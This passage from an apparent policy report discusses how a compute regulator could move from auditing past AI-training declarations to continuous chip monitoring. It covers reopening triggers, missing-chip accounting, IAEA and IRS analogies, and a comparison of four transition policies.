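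The regulator should still start monitoring the 95,500 chips, since waiting would only leave more computing unobserved. But it can't close the chip account, and a 90-day recount would come too late even if it could detect what the missing chips were doing. The regulator has to look for the missing chips by tracing their serial numbers through resellers and searching for undeclared buildings. It should also ask whether the developer has undeclared models.

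### Testing the monitors and overlapping the checks

Once the regulator has tested its sensors with known training jobs and checked the reference recordings for hidden training, it should run continuous monitoring alongside the old declaration checks for at least one full recount interval, and preferably through a major software update. During this overlap, the developer keeps declaring its computing in the old way while the sensors measure it independently. The regulator can then compare the two to judge how reliable the old declarations were.

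In the invented case, the 100,000 chips provide 9 million chip-days in 90 days. Suppose the developer declares 5.4 million chip-days of training, but the sensors detect 5.9 million. The undeclared 500,000 chip-days are enough for 1.7 runs at the EU threshold. If the developer leaves out that much when it knows someone is measuring, the regulator has reason to recheck the developer's earlier declarations. If the totals agree, the regulator learns less about them, because the developer may have been more careful than usual.

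Running both systems at once strains staff, because the same people have to install monitors and finish old inquiries. Answering alarms is urgent and can easily displace the inquiries. A regulator can notice this by publishing the number of open questions about old declarations each month. If the number stays the same and nobody has worked on the questions, the regulator has in effect already switched to continuous monitoring without deciding to.

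### When routine checks of the past can stop

Chips, models and runs need separate conditions.

**Chips.** The number of chips unaccounted for must be within the material quantity, and it should be so at two counts in a row, since a developer might borrow enough chips to pass one. Every scrapped chip needs a certificate. A dishonest or hurried official could relabel the 500 missing chips as scrapped, so an auditor should be suspicious if the number missing falls but the file contains no new evidence.

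The developer needs a current register of every model it keeps, runs or trains further, with each model's known history and cumulative compute. The regulator can accept the register without reconstructing every old model's training, and can let the developer disclose and justify gaps, as the European Commission does. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the Commission also doesn't require companies to retrain older models, or to make those models unlearn data, if that isn't feasible. If inspectors find a model in the job logs that isn't on the register, the register is out of date.

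The regulator can stop checking past training runs once another check would probably cost more than it is worth, as in the stopping model described earlier. It should still check any run that the declared chips could not have performed, because such a run suggests that some hardware was not declared.

The IAEA has long eased its nuclear checks once a set condition is met. It can reduce routine checks at certain facilities after drawing its "broader conclusion", the finding about peaceful use that took nearly 18 years in South Africa. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that by the end of 2020 the agency had reached this conclusion for 72 of 131 states with the necessary agreements and was still evaluating the other 59. Safeguards on declared material applied in all of them, so monitoring went ahead while questions about completeness were still open.

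Those figures also show that a conditional switch can take a long time. The agency drew its first broader conclusion in 1999, and two decades later it had not reached one for almost half of the eligible states. A regulator should therefore expect some developers to remain under both kinds of check for years.

One unresolved dispute should not block the switch to continuous monitoring. The IRS limits how many past tax years a company may have open when it joins the Compliance Assurance Process (CAP). But EY's *IRS announces program dates for Compliance Assurance Process for 2026 cycle* (2025) reports that years left open only because of certain issues under two recent laws do not count toward the limit. A compute regulator could similarly set aside a disagreement about how to count synthetic data, provided it named the exception in advance, but it should not do this for missing chips.

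Under the IRS's *Compliance Assurance Process (CAP) eligibility and suitability criteria*, a company also can't join the program if it is involved in an investigation or lawsuit that would limit the agency's access to current records. This condition is sensible for a compute regulator too, because if a developer withholds current data, the regulator has nothing to replace the old checks with. The tax comparison is limited, however, because companies apply to join the CAP, and a developer with something to hide would probably not apply.

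### Reopening the past

Once the routine checks stop, the developer needs some assurance that the regulator won't restart them arbitrarily. Tax law also offers a model for this. GROCO's *IRS Updates Procedures for Reopening Closed Cases* explains that the IRS generally reopens a closed case to a taxpayer's disadvantage if there was fraud or misrepresentation of material facts, if there was a substantial error under the agency's established position, or if not reopening the case would be a serious administrative omission.

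That standard is too high for a first look at old compute records, because the regulator would often be searching them for proof of fraud. But the IRS also allows some limited inquiries that don't count as reopening a case. A compute regulator could adopt the same two stages. After a trigger, it could ask questions and examine a few named records. It would fully reopen the account only if the answers didn't rule out an omission above the material quantity.

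The regulator should fix the reopening triggers in advance and say which records each one covers:

| Trigger | When it counts | Records to examine |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm that survives follow-up | A different kind of sensor confirms it, and the operator can't explain it | Job logs for those chips since the last clean check, and the reference recordings, which may contain the same activity |
| A sensor gap | Missed chip-days over a year, added to those of missing chips, approach the total for a full run | Job logs, network counts and electricity readings for the gap, plus a recount at the site |
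| A model more capable than its declared compute explains | Better methods, better data or a larger teacher model can't account for the difference | Checkpoints, data records and the chip account for the months of training |
| A credible informant | The informant knows details that an outsider would not, and at least one matches another record | Purchases, logs and staff lists for the site or run that the informant names |
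| Chips that surface elsewhere | Their serial numbers match chips sold to the developer | Sale, transfer and scrap records for the whole batch, and the shipping records behind them |

A short sensor gap can matter even when few chips are missing. If the 500 missing chips worked for a year, they would supply 182,500 chip-days. A one-day failure of all the sensors at the declared sites would leave another 100,000 chip-days unmonitored. The total of 282,500 is almost enough for a run at the EU threshold, although neither the missing chips nor the failure would be alarming alone. The regulator should therefore add the two together. Doing so assumes that the developer could move a partly trained model between the sites, which is cautious but not absurd.

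When a sensor fails, the regulator may be able to avoid a gap in monitoring by having the chips switched off. Scher and colleagues propose that operators switch off chips whenever inspectors can't confirm that they aren't being used for prohibited work, and that inspectors check that the chips stay off. For a national regulator, this would be too harsh a response to every broken sensor, but it is reasonable if a large site loses all its sensors for more than a few hours.

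A single chip can justify a wide search. Suppose a chip from the developer's scrap list responds to a location check in another country. One chip can't train a large model, but its destruction certificate was false, and the same recycling company may have signed the certificates for the other 1,499 chips on the list. If none were destroyed, the developer would be missing 2,000 chips instead of 500, and those chips could reach the threshold in 145 days. The regulator should re-examine all the scrap records from that company. It has no reason to repeat its checks of old training runs unless it finds that the chips had been in use.

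The opposite mistake is to reopen everything after every trigger. This would bring back the workload the regulator switched to avoid, and a company could exploit the policy by sending false tips about a rival. If most reopenings find nothing, the regulator should tighten the conditions in the second column of the table. If it never reopens anything, it should test whether the triggers work, for instance by withholding one sensor's data and seeing whether the regulator's staff respond.

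The power to reopen past declarations is also useless if the records no longer exist. The regulator should make developers keep records of chips they buy and scrap for as long as those chips could still be working, and keep a model's history for as long as anyone uses the model.

### Four policies compared

A government could organise the switch in several ways. The table gives the best case for each and its main weakness.

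| Policy | Best case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the past first | Monitoring starts from a reliable inventory, and staff can concentrate on old evidence before it disappears | Current computing goes unobserved, and a developer can prolong the delay |
| Monitor at once and investigate the past in parallel | The regulator stops losing information about the present | Staff have two jobs, and the opening inventory may be wrong for some time |
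| Switch by condition | Developers have a reason to cooperate, because good evidence brings fewer checks | A developer can stall, or officials can weaken the conditions |
| Switch by date | Everyone can plan for it, and nobody can delay it by arguing over evidence | A developer can hide an omission until the date passes |

If inspectors finish checking past records before continuous monitoring starts, the unmonitored period keeps growing while they work. In one year, the hypothetical developer's 100,000 chips could complete 126 runs at the EU threshold. A regulator that spent that year on old records would then have another year to reconstruct. Finishing the past first makes sense only if the monitors aren't ready, or for a few weeks while inspectors save evidence that is about to be lost.

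A fixed date is better suited to starting monitoring than to ending inquiries, because a set end to all checks of the past would reward companies for concealing it. The European Commission's fixed dates for enforcement and for older models to comply let companies prepare without negotiating individual terms, though neither date marks a switch to continuous monitoring.

For a domestic regulator with legal powers, the best choice is probably to start monitoring on a set date and end routine look-backs once set conditions are met. The regulator can demand records, enter buildings and fine a developer that stalls, so a developer gains little by blocking those conditions. A developer that refuses to account for its chips stays under both monitoring and look-backs. The regulator could end look-backs on a set date for companies that own far fewer than 790 chips, as long as it watches for companies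 that pool them.

Rival states have no such powers over each other. If the switch depended on meeting a condition, the inspected state could stall indefinitely, and the inspecting state could reject any evidence as insufficient. A fixed date would reward whichever side hid its chips better. They should therefore start monitoring declared sites at once and investigate the past in parallel. Inspectors in Iraq worked in much the same way, and Iran's case shows that a formally closed file can become important again.

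States may prefer to do much of the historical checking with their own intelligence services. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-party arms control treaties relied on the states' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. All ten clauses in their data that forbid interfering with the other side's satellites and similar systems also came from two-party treaties. An AI agreement could include such a clause, which would let each side look for hidden data centers without asking to read the other's old training logs. The agreement would still need automatic triggers for inspections, so that neither government has to make an accusation first.

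The two governments could give opponents of the agreement less to exploit by agreeing on a list of open questions at the start and easing particular inspections as they resolve each question. They would have to allow for new questions, but a discovery about one batch of chips would not by itself put the whole agreement in doubt.
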